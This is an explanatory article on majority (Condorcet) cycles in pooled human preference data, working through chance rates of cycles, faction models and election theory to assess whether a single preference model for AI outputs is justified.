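# Preference cycles in pooled human judgments and the choice of a single preference model

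## How consistent raters can produce a circular majority

A majority cycle, or Condorcet cycle, occurs when one majority of a group prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and another prefers C to A. It is named after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described it in 1785. Three raters and three items are enough to produce one. Suppose the raters rank the items, from best to worst, as ABC, BCA and CAB. The raters with ABC and CAB put A above B, those with ABC and BCA put B above C, and those with BCA and CAB put C above A. Each of these majorities is two to one. Every rater has a complete and consistent ranking, and the cycle appears only when their votes are combined.

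The loop is a problem for anyone who wants to combine many people's judgments into one ranking or scoring rule. Developers of image generators and chatbots routinely do this when they show people two outputs at a time, ask which is better, and use the pooled answers to train a preference model, a program that predicts which output people will favour. Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *TASTE*, counted cycles among professional designers who ranked AI-made graphics, found fewer than random rankings would give, and concluded that one model for all raters is the right choice. Whether that conclusion follows depends on what else can affect the count and on what the model is for.

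A cyclic triple is a set of three items whose pairwise majorities form a loop. If the number of raters is odd and nobody declares a tie, every longer loop contains a cyclic triple, so checking triples is enough to detect any loop. For example, suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a loop, and if A beats C, then A, C and D form one. A panel is the group of raters who judge the same set of items, and the cycle rate of a dataset is the share of its panels with at least one cyclic triple.

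A panel can have a cyclic triple and still agree on a favourite. Gehrlein (1983), in *Condorcet's Paradox*, gives the example of three voters with the rankings ABCD, ACDB and ADBC. All three put A first, but majorities prefer B to C, C to D, and D to B. The cycle doesn't affect the choice of the best item, but it prevents the majority preferences from giving a full order.

### Where cycles in pooled data come from

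Condorcet's panel shows that pooling consistent rankings can by itself produce a circular majority. Harrison-Trainor (2020), in *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters*, cites Debord's 1987 theorem that, given enough raters, consistent rankings can produce any pattern of majorities with any margins, provided the margins are all odd or all even. Pooled data can also contain cycles for reasons unrelated to differences in taste.

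Some individuals have circular preferences. In an experiment that Gehrlein ran with Bonwit, 154 juveniles compared six ways of spending their time, such as reading, watching television or being with friends, in fifteen pairs. Nineteen of them, about 12 percent, gave answers that contained a loop. That is far below the 98 percent expected from random answers, since only 720 of the 32,768 possible answer sheets are free of loops. When the researchers removed the nineteen, the majorities of the other 135 formed an order without loops. Among the designers, Zhu and colleagues found no circular triples within any one person's answers.

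Errors on closely matched items are another source of cycles. *Intransivity on paired-comparisons instruments* reports that earlier research linked circular judgments to the distance between items, because closer items are easier to put in the wrong order. Suppose a rater's true order is A, B, C and the rater's errors are independent. If the rater gets each neighbouring pair right 90 percent of the time, and A against C right 99 percent of the time, the three answers form a loop about 2 percent of the time. If the items are so similar that these figures drop to 55 and 60 percent, the answers form a loop about 24 percent of the time, almost as often as pure guesses. Pooling does not remove the problem, because five raters who can barely tell two items apart will often split three to two, and then a single error is enough to reverse the majority.

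Finally, different people may judge different pairs, which is common where many AI systems compete. *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) deals with records in which each voter sees only a small subset of the systems under evaluation. Suppose 60 percent of a pool of raters always rank the items ABC and 40 percent always rank them CBA. If everybody judges every pair, the majority order is ABC and there is no loop. But if the people who happen to judge A against C come mostly from the 40 percent, C wins that pair, and the record shows A over B, B over C and C over A, even though no single group of people held all three majorities. Panels in which every rater ranks every item avoid this problem.

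### How many cycles chance produces

Judging whether a cycle rate is low or high requires a baseline. The usual one is the random-ordering null, which voting theorists call impartial culture. It assumes that each rater independently draws one complete ranking, with all rankings equally likely. Each rater is therefore self-consistent, but the raters have no shared tastes.

For three items and three raters, one can work out by hand how many combinations of rankings produce a circular majority. Three items have six possible rankings, so three raters can produce 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 different profiles, where a profile lists which rater holds which ranking. The loop A over B, B over C, C over A needs at least two votes for each link, or six in all. The rankings ABC, BCA and CAB each agree with two of the links, and the other three (ACB, BAC and CBA) agree with only one. Three raters can therefore supply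 six votes only if all of them hold rankings from the first group, and each link gets two votes only if each rater holds a different one. This is Condorcet's panel, and its three rankings can be assigned to three raters in six ways. The loop in the opposite direction accounts for six more profiles, so 12 of the 216 are circular, which is 1/18, or about 0.056.

With five raters, each link needs three votes, so a loop needs at least nine. A loop forms if all five raters hold rankings from the set ABC, BCA and CAB and no more than two hold the same one, which happens in 90 profiles. It also forms with four such raters and one from outside the set if each link gets three votes, which happens in another 180. The opposite loop doubles the total to 540 of 7,776 profiles, or 5/72 (0.069). These counts match the chances of avoiding a loop that Harrison-Trainor lists, 0.94444 for three voters and 0.93056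 for five. As the number of raters grows, the rate rises towards a limit of about 0.088, which Guilbaud published in 1952.

The coin-flip null instead assumes that the result of every pair is an independent fair coin flip. Three items have three pairs and eight possible outcomes, two of which are loops, so the loop rate is 1/4. This rate is the same for any odd number of raters, because a majority of fair flips is itself a fair flip. Four items have six pairs and 64 possible outcomes. Of these, 24 are orders, one for each way of ranking four items, and the other 40 contain a loop, so the rate is 40/64, or 0.625.

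Random orderings produce cycles much less often than coin flips do because the pairwise results within a ranking are correlated. A rater who puts A above B has probably ranked A high, and so also puts A above C in two cases out of three. Harrison-Trainor expresses this as a correlation of 1/3 between the two results on one ballot. Adding ballots doesn't change the correlation between the margins, so the rate levels off near 0.088 instead of rising to 1/4. He also proves that in large electorates, for margins of a given overall size, more circular margins are less likely to arise. Complete rankings will therefore look orderly when compared with the coin-flip rate, even if the raters chose them at random.

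The designers' panels had four items and five raters. Four items contain four triples, one for each item left out. A random ranking of four items is also a random ranking of any three of them, so each triple has a 5/72 chance of being cyclic, and the expected number of cyclic triples is 4 × 5/72, or 0.278. The share of panels with at least one cyclic triple is lower because some panels contain two, the maximum. DeMeyer and Plott (1970) addressed this kind of calculation in *The Probability of a Cyclical Majority*, and Gehrlein reports their probability of a result without cycles for four items and five voters as 0.7896, which leaves 0.2104 for panels with a cycle. Zhu and colleagues simulated 200,000 random panels and got 0.211, which matches within simulation error.

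Random panels have an average of 0.278 cyclic triples, and 21.0 percent have at least one, so about 7 percent have two and about 14 percent have exactly one. Half of the panels with exactly one, or about 7 percent of all panels, have a clear winner above the loop, as in Gehrlein's example with A on top. Thus, even with random rankings, about a third of the circular panels still agree by majority on the best item.

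| Items | 3 raters | 5 raters | Very many raters | Coin-flip null |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.056 | 0.069 | 0.088 | 0.250 |
| 4 | 0.170 | 0.210 | 0.261 | 0.625 |

For five items and very many raters, random orderings produce cycles at a rate of about 0.47. Interpreting a cycle rate therefore requires knowing the numbers of items and raters. For example, a rate of 0.15 is more than twice the chance level for three items and five raters, below chance for four items and five raters, and less than a third of the chance level for five items and very many raters.

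The rate of cycles expected by chance depends on how the random rankings are generated, even among methods that favour no item. Under the random-ordering null, every profile is equally likely, and the rate for three items and five raters is 0.069. Gehrlein gives a formula for a variant in which every tally (so many raters with ABC, so many with ACB, and so on) is equally likely instead. Lopsided tallies, in which many raters happen to agree, are then more common, and the rate falls to 0.048. A theorem about elections shows that the rate under the random-ordering null is near the maximum for a wide class of populations.

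### Models of pooled preference

Kendall's tau measures the agreement between two rankings. It is the number of pairs of items that both rankings order the same way, minus the number they order differently, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings score +1, reversed rankings −1, and random ones average 0. Any two raters on Condorcet's panel agree about one pair and disagree about two, so their tau is −1/3. A panel with the rankings ABC, CBA and BAC has the same average tau, but its majority order is BAC, with no cycle. Studies therefore have to measure average agreement and circularity separately.

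The Bradley–Terry model gives each item a score, *s*, and makes the odds of winning a pair depend only on the score difference:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(*s*(B) − *s*(A)))

An item one point ahead wins about 73 percent of the time. Because each item's score is a single number, the model cannot represent a cycle. If it is fitted to Condorcet's panel, it gives all three items the same score and predicts an even split on every pair, although the actual votes divided two to one. Ma and colleagues object to score-based evaluation because raters with different tastes can have circular majorities, which a model that imposes an order will misdescribe.

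In the Mallows model, raters share one central ranking and depart from it only through individual noise. Each pair that a rater orders differently from the central ranking multiplies the probability of that rater's ranking by a fixed factor between 0 and 1. With a factor of 1, all rankings are equally likely, which is the random-ordering null. With a factor of 1/2, the cycle rate for three items and three raters drops from the null's 0.056 to 0.031. This is the reasoning behind the idea that a shared ordering pushes cycles below the chance rate.

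A mixture model has a separate central ranking or set of scores for each latent group of raters. The groups are latent because nobody recorded who belongs to which, so the fitting procedure has to infer it. A faction is a latent group whose ordering differs from those of the other groups. If three factions of equal size hold the orderings ABC, BCA and CAB, two-thirds of raters prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. This cycle becomes more certain as the panel grows. Zhu and colleagues rely on this contrast when they read a rate of cycles below chance as a sign of shared ordering and a rate above chance as a sign of factions.

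An aggregate model is a single preference model, of any form, for all raters' judgments together. A personal model is fitted or adapted to one rater.

### Four things that "one model suffices" can mean

The claim that an aggregate model is enough can be read in at least four ways, and some readings can be true while others are false even in a small example. In one such example, 60 percent of raters always rank the items ABC, 40 percent always rank them CBA, and everyone judges every pair.

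1. One order matches the majority. A panel with an odd number of raters and no cyclic triple has exactly this property, so a cycle rate bears on it directly. The pool has it too, with the order ABC. Condorcet's panel does not: whatever order one writes down, it contradicts at least one of the three majorities.

2. One score per item predicts the win rates. This asks for more than the right winner. In the pool, A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each with 60 percent of the votes. Bradley–Terry scores that gave 60 percent for both neighbouring pairs would force 69 percent for A against C, so the best fit is a compromise, about 57 percent for the neighbours and 63 percent for the outer pair. Strictly speaking the model is wrong, but an error of three points would be tolerable for many purposes.

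3. No group or personal model predicts new choices better. Here the pool fails badly. An aggregate model that always backs the majority gets 60 percent of individual choices right, while a personal model that has seen one choice from a rater can get all the others right. Real raters are noisier than this and usually supply few answers each, so a pooled model may still predict better in practice even where tastes differ. Which of them does better depends on how much data there is per person, and only a direct comparison on choices that neither model has seen can settle it.

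4. The result is acceptable to the raters it overrules. In the pool, 40 percent of the people would see their least favourite item come first every time. Whether they can live with that depends on what is at stake, how strongly they feel and whether they had any say in the rule, and rankings record none of it. People might well accept an aggregate model of poster layouts that predicts their own choices poorly, and refuse one for political answers that predicts them rather well.

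## Small constructed panels with known divisions

Zhu and colleagues' case against factions assumes that factions with "mutually orthogonal preferences" push the cycle rate above the random-ordering null. One way to check this assumption is to build panels with chosen divisions and count their cycles. The panels below have three items and five raters, so the null rate is 5/72, or 0.069. The rates and tau values were calculated for this reference unless the text names a source.

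### Factions with reversed or unrelated orders

If three raters hold the order ABC and two hold its reverse, CBA, the two groups disagree on every pair, but the panel has no cycle because the three outvote the two each time and the majority order is ABC. The same is true of any two factions whose members agree among themselves, whatever their orders and however many items they rank, as long as the number of raters is odd, because the larger faction then wins every pair. The cycle rate is 0, while the premise predicts a rate above 0.069.

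"Orthogonal" may mean unrelated rather than reversed. In that case, each faction draws a random order for each new set of items, independently of the other factions, and all its members hold that order. If one faction has three or more members, it decides every pair and the cycle rate is again 0. Excluding the null case of five separate individuals, two divisions of five raters remain, 2-2-1 and 2-1-1-1.

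When the factions have sizes 2, 2 and 1, any two can outvote the third. The factions therefore act like three single raters with random orders, and the cycle rate is 1/18, or about 0.056.

When five raters are split into groups of 2, 1, 1 and 1, the four groups' independent orders give 6 × 6 × 6 × 6 = 1,296 profiles. As in any panel of five, the loop A over B, B over C, C over A can occur only if at least four raters each hold one of the orders ABC, BCA or CAB.

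- If all five do, no order can have more than two holders. The faction of two takes one of the three orders, and the three single raters divide two to one between the other two orders, which they can do in six ways. That makes 3 × 6 = 18 profiles.
- If exactly four do, the outsider must be a single rater who holds the reverse of the pair's order, and the other two single raters must hold the two remaining orders of the set. There are three orders for the pair, three choices of outsider and two ways to assign the rest, which makes another 18 profiles.

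Counting the opposite loop doubles the total to 72 of 1,296, or 1/18 again. Unrelated factions therefore never produce cycles more often than the null on these panels, and most divisions produce them much less often. With four items, the number the designers ranked, a panel split 2–2–1 has the same cycle rate as three raters, 0.170, against a null of 0.210.

The cycle rate is lower still if the five raters are drawn at random from a large population with three equally large, unrelated factions. The panel then divides 2–2–1 in 90 of 243 cases. Otherwise, some faction has at least three members, and its majority prevents a cycle. The cycle rate is therefore 90/243 × 1/18, or 0.021, less than a third of the null rate.

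### Factions with rotated orders

Some factions do raise the rate, and a formula shows which. Suppose five raters draw their orders independently from the same population. Let *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ be the shares of the population that hold ABC, BCA and CAB, and let *q*₁, *q*₂ and *q*₃ be the shares that hold the reverses of those orders, CBA, ACB and BAC. The probability of the loop A over B, B over C, C over A is

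30 *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ (*p*₁*p*₂ + *p*₁*p*₃ + *p*₂*p*₃) + 60 *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ (*p*₁*q*₁ + *p*₂*q*₂ + *p*₃*q*₃)

The part with the factor 30 covers panels in which all five raters hold ABC, BCA or CAB, divided 2–2–1. The part with the factor 60 covers panels in which two raters hold one of these orders, one rater holds each of the other two, and the fifth holds the reverse of the order held by two. Exchanging the *p*s and *q*s gives the probability of the opposite loop. If all six shares are 1/6, the probabilities of the two loops add up to 5/72, which is the correct value.

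Everything in the formula is multiplied by *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃, so this loop cannot occur unless each of the orders ABC, BCA and CAB is held by some raters. Many divided populations don't meet this condition. For example, A might be an illustrated poster and B and C two plain typographic ones. Some raters love illustration and others dislike it, and within each camp people differ over B and C. This gives four factions, with the orders ABC, ACB, BCA and CBA. Nobody ranks A in the middle, so nobody holds CAB or BAC, neither loop can form, and the cycle rate is 0.

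If ABC, BCA and CAB are the only orders held and are equally common, the rate is 30 × 1/27 × 1/3 = 90/243, or 0.37, more than five times the null rate. Such orders could arise if one group judged posters by typography, another by colour and another by layout, and each poster was best on one quality, middling on another and worst on the third. Groups that disagree about what matters won't produce this pattern unless the posters' strengths also rotate in this way. Three groups with unrelated orders hold a rotated set only once in 18 times, which is why their rate was only 0.021.

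These figures are for panels drawn afresh from a population. When the same five people rank every set, as in Zhu and colleagues' study, the panel is a fixed cohort and the faction sizes stay the same. A cohort divided 2–2–1 would produce a cycle on every set of items with rotated orders, and one divided 3–1–1 would never produce a cycle.

The three factions need not be equally large. If half the population holds ABC and a quarter holds each of BCA and CAB, the formula gives a cycle rate of 30 × 1/32 × 5/16, or 0.29. Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman (2003), in *The impartial culture maximizes the probability of majority cycles*, use nearly these shares to show the limits of their theorem about very large populations. They put ABC slightly above one half, so the population has a majority order, with A narrowly ahead of C. A panel can easily reverse that narrow majority, which usually produces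 a cycle. With a fairly large panel and a small enough lead for A, the cycle rate comes close to 1/2. Cycles in panels therefore don't prove that the population has a cycle, even when they are far more common than chance.

### A shared ordering, and factions with noise

The other half of Zhu and colleagues' premise is that a shared ordering with individual noise lowers the rate. Here the constructed panels agree with them. In a Mallows model with ABC as the central ranking and a factor of 1/2, the six rankings have these probabilities:

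| Ranking | Pairs reversed | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| ABC | 0 | 8/21 |
| ACB, BAC | 1 | 4/21 each |
| BCA, CAB | 2 | 2/21 each |
| CBA | 3 | 1/21 |

Three raters form Condorcet's panel or its mirror image with probability 6 × (8 × 2 × 2 + 4 × 1 × 4) / 21³ = 288/9,261, or 0.031, compared with 0.056 under the null. With five raters, the longer formula gives 0.028, compared with 0.069. The gap widens because a larger panel averages out more of the noise.

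A low cycle rate favours a shared ordering over factions only if noisy factions would produce a higher rate. Suppose half the population follows this Mallows model around ABC and the other half follows the same model around CBA. ABC and CBA then have probability 3/14 each, and the other four rankings have 2/14 each. The formula gives a rate of 0.067 for five raters, just under the null. The rate cannot exceed the null at any noise level, because every such even mixture makes each ranking exactly as common as its reverse. Gehrlein proved that populations of that kind never exceed the null with three items, as Tsetlin and colleagues report. Two equal camps with opposite preferences will therefore not produce the elevated rate that Zhu and colleagues looked for.

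Factions with unrelated orders are a harder case for the cycle test. In this example, a panel of five splits into factions of three and two, each with its own random central ranking of A, B and C. Each pair reversed from the central ranking cuts a ranking's probability to a quarter, so rankings with 0, 1, 2 and 3 reversed pairs have probabilities of 64/105, 16/105, 4/105 and 1/105. Fixing the larger faction's centre at ABC does not change the answer, so the calculation only has to average over the six possible centres of the smaller faction. The probability that the smaller faction's two members hold any two given rankings is then 4,641, 2,184, 816 or 384 out of 66,150 for rankings that differ on 0, 1, 2 or 3 pairs. Adding up the probabilities of the 540 circular profiles gives a cycle rate of 0.030, compared with 0.028 for the panel with one shared ordering. Distinguishing these rates would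 take an unrealistic number of panels.

So a rate below the null is evidence against rotated orders that each have a substantial following on a large share of the item sets. It is not evidence against two factions of any kind considered here, several factions when one holds a majority, or groups whose orders are unrelated. An average over item sets can also obscure rotated factions that occur in only some of them. If about 12 percent of the sets had three equal rotated factions, with a rate of 0.37, and the rest had the shared ordering above, with a rate of 0.028, the overall rate would be 0.069.

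### What pooled win rates hide

Keeping only the percentage of votes on each pair leaves even less information about the raters. If half the raters always answer according to the ranking ABC and half according to CBA, every pair splits 50–50. The same split results if every rater flips a coin for each answer, or if each holds a complete ranking chosen at random.

When the same five raters judge all three pairs, the cycle rate is 0 for the two camps, 0.069 for the random rankings and 0.25 for the coin-flippers, so the most sharply divided population has the fewest cycles. If different people judge each pair, however, the majority on each pair is independent of the others and equally likely to go either way, so all three populations have a cycle rate of 0.25.

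Uneven results are equally ambiguous. A pool where 60 percent of people prefer the order ABC and 40 percent prefer CBA has the same win rates as one where 20 percent prefer ABC and 80 percent choose by coin flip, since 20 percent plus half of 80 percent is 60 percent. But nobody in the second pool has a settled preference for any order other than ABC.

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) gives a formal version of this problem. In their model, each output has measurable features, such as relevance or style, and each rater gives each feature a personal weight. An output's score is the weighted sum of its features, and the rater chooses between outputs with Bradley–Terry probabilities based on the scores. The task is to recover the distribution of weights in the population, which would reveal any latent groups.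 They prove that this is impossible if each rater supplies only one choice between two outputs, even with infinitely many raters. The proof mixes equal numbers of raters with exactly opposite weights. Every comparison then splits 50–50 whatever the weights are, so the votes cannot reveal them.

A single choice from three options can be enough. The two camps show why: asked for their favourite among A, B and C, half the raters say A, half say C and nobody says B, while coin-flippers choose B a third of the time. For the general result Chidambaram and colleagues rely on a 2012 theorem by Fox and colleagues from econometrics. It applies to the same scoring model and has these conditions:

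- There are at least three options in each choice.
- The options' features vary freely over some range around zero, so that the data can separate the effect of one feature from another.
- The options that a rater sees don't depend on that rater's tastes.
- Extreme weights are rare enough for the averages of the weights' powers to pin down their distribution, which holds for normal and uniform distributions, among others.

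The impossibility also no longer holds if each rater makes many varied choices between two outputs. If the comparisons vary in as many independent ways as there are features, the rater's choice probabilities determine the weights exactly. But one answer per pair doesn't reveal a probability, and as Chidambaram and colleagues point out, realistic models have so many features that each person would need to answer an enormous number of questions. The negative result therefore applies when each person gives one anonymous binary answer, and in principle it doesn't prevent a study in which named raters each rank many sets from succeeding.

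Identifiable groups can still be hard to find. In one simulation, Chidambaram and colleagues created artificial raters with three personalities, two of which were exact opposites and made up 30 percent of the population each. Each rater picked one phrase from either two or three options. An algorithm then inferred the groups and trained a language model for each. With two options, the best model for each opposed group reached accuracies of 51.5 and 55.0 percent on that group's choices. With three options, both figures rose to 58.4 percent, while the figure for the remaining group fell from 65.1 to 63.4 percent. Models that had the true group labels and plenty of data reached 76.0 and 77.3 percent for the opposed groups, so most of the gap remained even with the third option.

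Anonymous votes also don't show how strongly people feel. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that anonymous preferences are not enough to learn the average score across user types. Standard training on such data instead produces a model that agrees with the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often people prefer it to the alternatives.

### What rater identities add

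The simplest way to distinguish lasting differences between raters from noise is to ask the same person the same question twice. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) work out exactly how much this reveals. They code a vote for A as +1 and a vote for B as −1, then consider the average answer each rater would give if asked the question over and over. A rater who flips a coin has an average of 0, and one who always votes for A has an average of +1. Saravanan and colleagues call the variance of these averages across raters persistent disagreement.

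Anonymous votes determine only the overall mean. If a vote for A counts as +1 and a vote for B as −1, a 60–40 result has a mean of 0.2. Persistent disagreement can then be anything from 0, if every rater votes for A with probability 0.6, to 0.96, if 60 percent of raters always choose A and 40 percent always choose B. Some raters may also have no preference and choose at random because they have to answer, which could account for up to 80 percent of the answers in this case. Letting people answer "no preference" measures that share directly, but it does not separate settled differences from noise among the other raters.

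Asking raters the same question more than once separates persistent disagreement between raters from random variation in each rater's answers. The rate at which two different raters disagree, minus the rate at which one rater contradicts their own earlier answer, is exactly half the persistent disagreement. In the pool where 60 percent of raters rank ABC and 40 percent rank CBA, two random raters disagree 48 percent of the time and nobody contradicts themselves, so persistent disagreement is 0.96. If instead every rater votes for A with probability 0.6, both rates are 48 percent and persistent disagreement is 0.

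The result assumes that the two answers are independent given the rater's tastes. A rater who remembers the first answer and repeats it to be consistent would make noise look like settled taste, so a real study would have to space or disguise the repeats. Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on synthetic data they built to match the theory. They created three kinds of cases, which called for averaging away noise, personalizing, or asking further questions, and gave all three the same win rates. A rule that used only anonymous votes did little better than guessing, and only a combination of repeats and "no preference" answers reliably identified all three.

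For one comparison whose true values lie 0.1 from the decision thresholds, a 95 percent guarantee of success takes about 15,000 repeat pairs and 61,000 anonymous votes. These are worst-case bounds, and the paper's simulations succeeded with far smaller samples, but measuring persistent disagreement for every pair of outputs would still be expensive.

Complete rankings offer an easier check, because they link one rater's answers across different pairs. Kendall's tau between two raters reflects that link, but the average tau of a whole panel depends only on how the votes divide on each pair of items. A 5–0 vote contributes +1, a 4–1 vote contributes +0.2 (six pairs of raters agree and four disagree) and a 3–2 vote contributes −0.2 (four agree and six disagree). Three raters who rank the items ABC and two who rank them CBA therefore have a mean tau of −0.2, but so do five coin-flippers who happen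 to divide 3–2 on every pair. The two panels can be distinguished by the ten individual values. In the factional panel, four pairs of raters have a tau of +1 and six have −1, and the same raters agree with each other on set after set. Among coin-flippers, the average tau for every pair of raters approaches 0 over many sets.

Zhu and colleagues had the designers rank the graphics separately on nine criteria, such as visual hierarchy, and mean tau was positive on all nine, from about +0.10 to +0.22. This is evidence against a 3–2 split between a ranking and its reverse, which would give −0.2, but it excludes little else. If three raters share one ranking of four items, two share another, and the rankings disagree on *d* of the six pairs, mean tau is 1 − 0.2*d*. That is negative only when *d* is 6, zero when *d* is 5, and already +0.2 when *d* is 4. Mean tau would also be +0.2 if four designers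 agreed and the fifth reversed their order.

The two statistics exclude different things, as the three-item panels show. For panels drawn from a population, the table gives the expected tau.

| Five raters, three items | Cycle rate | Mean tau |
|---|---|---|
| Random orderings | 0.069 | 0 |
| Three ABC, two CBA | 0 | −0.20 |
| Four ABC, one CBA | 0 | +0.20 |
| Unrelated factions, 3–2 | 0 | +0.40 |
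| Unrelated factions, 2–2–1 | 0.056 | +0.20 |
| Rotated orders, equally common | 0.370 | +0.11 |
| Rotated orders, shares 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.293 | +0.17 |
| Equal camps around ABC and CBA, noisy | 0.067 | 0 |
| Shared ordering, noisy | 0.028 | +0.17 |
| Unrelated factions, 3–2, noisy | 0.030 | +0.19 |

The cycle rate is needed to exclude rotated factions, because their tau is positive, and tau is needed to exclude evenly matched, opposed camps, because they have few cycles. The last two panels, one with a shared ordering and the other with two unrelated factions, have almost the same tau and cycle rate, so neither statistic separates them.

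The agreement between each pair of raters, averaged over many sets of items, would distinguish the two panels. Under the shared ordering, every pair has an average tau of about 0.17. In the noisy factional panel, pairs within a faction average 0.47 and pairs from different factions average 0. Zhu and colleagues computed agreement for each pair of designers, but they display only each designer's average agreement with the other four, which obscures differences between pairs. In the noisy factional panel, this average would be 0.23 for members of the larger faction and 0.12 for members of the smaller one. The two raters in the smaller faction would then appear to agree less with everyone, even though they agree quite well with each other.

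## Voters in real elections

Elections pool far more judgments than the designers' panels of five, and voters often disagree sharply, so elections are a useful comparison. Researchers have found very few cycles among voters. That is evidence of agreement only if a large electorate without such agreement would produce more cycles.

### Why large electorates rarely have cycles

Tsetlin and colleagues treat an electorate as a random sample from a population and calculate how often its majorities form a cycle as the sample grows without limit. They prove that, with three options and a population whose own majorities do not form a cycle, very large samples can contain cycles only if every pair of options is tied in the population.

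To see why, suppose more people in the population prefer A to B than the reverse. Since the population has no loop, A must also lead C, or C must lead B. If A leads C, the loop A over B, B over C, C over A requires C to beat A in the sample, and the opposite loop requires B to beat A. Either result would reverse a majority of the population, which a large enough sample almost never does. The same reasoning applies if C leads B.

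If every pair has a lead of at least ten percentage points, such as 55 to 45, a sample of 951 voters is enough to keep the risk of a wrong majority at about 1 in 1,000 per pair. The risk of a cycle among three options is then at most about 3 in 1,000.

That leaves the populations in which all three pairs are tied. Here Tsetlin and colleagues prove that random ordering gives the highest cycle rate. If everybody has a complete ranking, their formula for the rate simplifies to

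1/4 − (1/2π) × [arcsin(1 − 2*m*(A)) + arcsin(1 − 2*m*(B)) + arcsin(1 − 2*m*(C))]

where *m*(A) is the share of people who rank A in the middle, and likewise for B and C. The middle position matters because every option in a loop wins one of its two contests and loses the other, and a single ranking gives that pattern only to its middle option. Cycles are therefore most likely when the three options share the middle position equally.

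| Share ranking A, B and C in the middle | Cycle rate in very large samples |
|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 (random ordering) | 0.088 |
| 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 0.083 |
| 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.057 |
| 0, 1, 0 (half ABC, half CBA) | 0 |

Tsetlin and colleagues only conjecture that random ordering is the worst case for more than three options, because a proof seemed intractable to them. They argue that every possible loop has a chance only if the population has ties in every triple. It also seems plausible that the overall cycle rate is highest when the rate for each triple is highest, which again points to random ordering. Relabelling the options doesn't change the cycle rate, so one would expect the worst case to treat all options alike.

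Tsetlin and colleagues wrote their paper partly in response to a 1995 study by Jones and colleagues, who let simulated voters be indifferent between candidates. With three candidates and about a million voters, this lowered the cycle rate from 0.088 to 0.056. Because real cycles are rare, Jones and colleagues took the lower rate as a sign that their model was more realistic. Tsetlin and colleagues reply that in very large samples any departure from random ordering lowers the rate, realistic or not, unless the population's own majority preferences form a cycle. Eliminating cycles therefore "need not provide any new insight into the actual political and social process". The same objection applies to inferring a shared ordering from a low cycle rate in a large electorate, because almost any other departure from randomness would also lower the rate.

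### Small samples and circular populations

The theorem doesn't carry over to samples of a fixed size, as the counterexample with unequal rotated factions showed. Suppose 51 percent of the population has the ranking ABC, 24.5 percent has BCA and 24.5 percent has CAB. A then leads B by about three to one, B leads C by about three to one, and A leads C by only 51 to 49. In a sample of 101 people, the two large majorities will almost certainly still be majorities, but the small one will be reversed about 42 percent of the time, which creates a cycle. In a sample of 10,001 people, the rate falls to about 2 percent.

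The cycle rate of nearly 1/2 that Tsetlin and colleagues derive for a very small lead applies only to fairly large samples. With three voters, the rate approaches 0.19 as the lead shrinks. The highest rate that any population of complete rankings can produce with three voters is 0.22, which occurs when the population consists of three equal factions with rotated orders. Both rates are well above the null.

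The majority preferences of a whole population can also form a cycle. In *Some Remarks on the Probability of Cycles*, List (2001) examines populations whose complete rankings depart slightly but systematically from random ordering. He starts from a rule he attributes to Nicholas Miller, which uses three differences between the numbers of voters with opposite rankings: ABC minus CBA, BCA minus ACB, and CAB minus BAC. The majorities form a cycle if and only if the three differences have the same sign and none is as large as the other two combined.

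As the electorate grows, the ratios between its differences approach those in the population. The cycle rate therefore converges to 1 if the population meets Miller's condition and to 0 if it clearly fails it. Suppose all six rankings start with equal shares, and one percentage point of the population then moves from CBA to ABC. Only one difference is now above zero, so the majority order is ABC and cycles disappear as the electorate grows. Now suppose instead that ABC, BCA and CAB each have 17 percent and the other three rankings each have 16.33 percent. All three differences are then positive and equal. Each majority in the cycle is only 50.3 percent, yet an electorate of a million would produce a cycle almost every time.

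List thinks convergence to 0 is the more typical outcome, because a population can fail Miller's condition in many ways but meet it in only a few. If every combination of shares for the six rankings is equally likely, 1/16 of populations are circular. Tsetlin and colleagues report the same figure as the large-sample limit for the variant of the null in which every tally is equally likely. List says the question of which kind of population is common is empirical, but he finds the kind without cycles more plausible because observers have seen so few cycles.

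In a large electorate, even a slight regularity in the population's preferences has a large effect on the cycle rate. With five raters, chance has much more influence, so it takes a stronger regularity than in an election to bring the cycle rate well below the null.

### Preferences along a line

Single-peakedness is the best-known pattern of preferences that rules out cycles. Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be placed along a line so that each person has a favourite position and likes options less the further they are from it on either side. The standard example is parties on a left–right scale, but the line could also run from plain posters to ornate ones.

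Suppose A is the plainest of three posters, C the most ornate, and B lies between them. Voters who like plain posters may rank them ABC, those who like ornate ones may rank them CBA, and those in between may choose BAC or BCA. B is never the poster furthest from anyone's taste, so nobody ranks it last, and the rankings ACB and CAB do not occur. Each of the two possible loops needs one of those rankings, so neither can form. *Map of Elections* (2024) notes that with preferences like these and an odd number of voters, there is always a Condorcet winner, an option that beats each of the others by majority. It is the favourite of the median voter, the person in the middle when voters are lined up from plainest taste to most ornate.

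The cycle rate is 0 wherever people stand on the line, whether they crowd around the centre or gather at the two ends with nobody between them.

Feld and Grofman (1986), in *Partial single-peakedness*, list two other patterns that make a cycle among three options impossible. In one, a particular option is nobody's first choice. In the other, which they call polarisation, everybody ranks one particular option either first or last, as with the illustrated poster in the constructed panels.

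Perfect single-peakedness is rare, because it allows only a small fraction of the possible rankings when there are many options. On a given line, 4 of the 6 rankings of three options are single-peaked, but only 16 of the 120 rankings of five options and about 1 percent of the rankings of seven. Even one exception can create a cycle. Suppose 50 voters rank three options ABC, 50 rank them BCA and one ranks them CAB. All but the last voter have single-peaked rankings on a line ordered A, B, C, yet A beats B by 51 to 50, B beats C by 100 to 1, and C beats A by 51 to 50.

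Such cases need nearly exact ties. In simulations published in 1969, Richard Niemi drew groups of random rankings of three options and sorted the groups by the share of rankings that were single-peaked on some common line. Groups with a larger share were more likely to have a majority order, as were larger groups with the same share.

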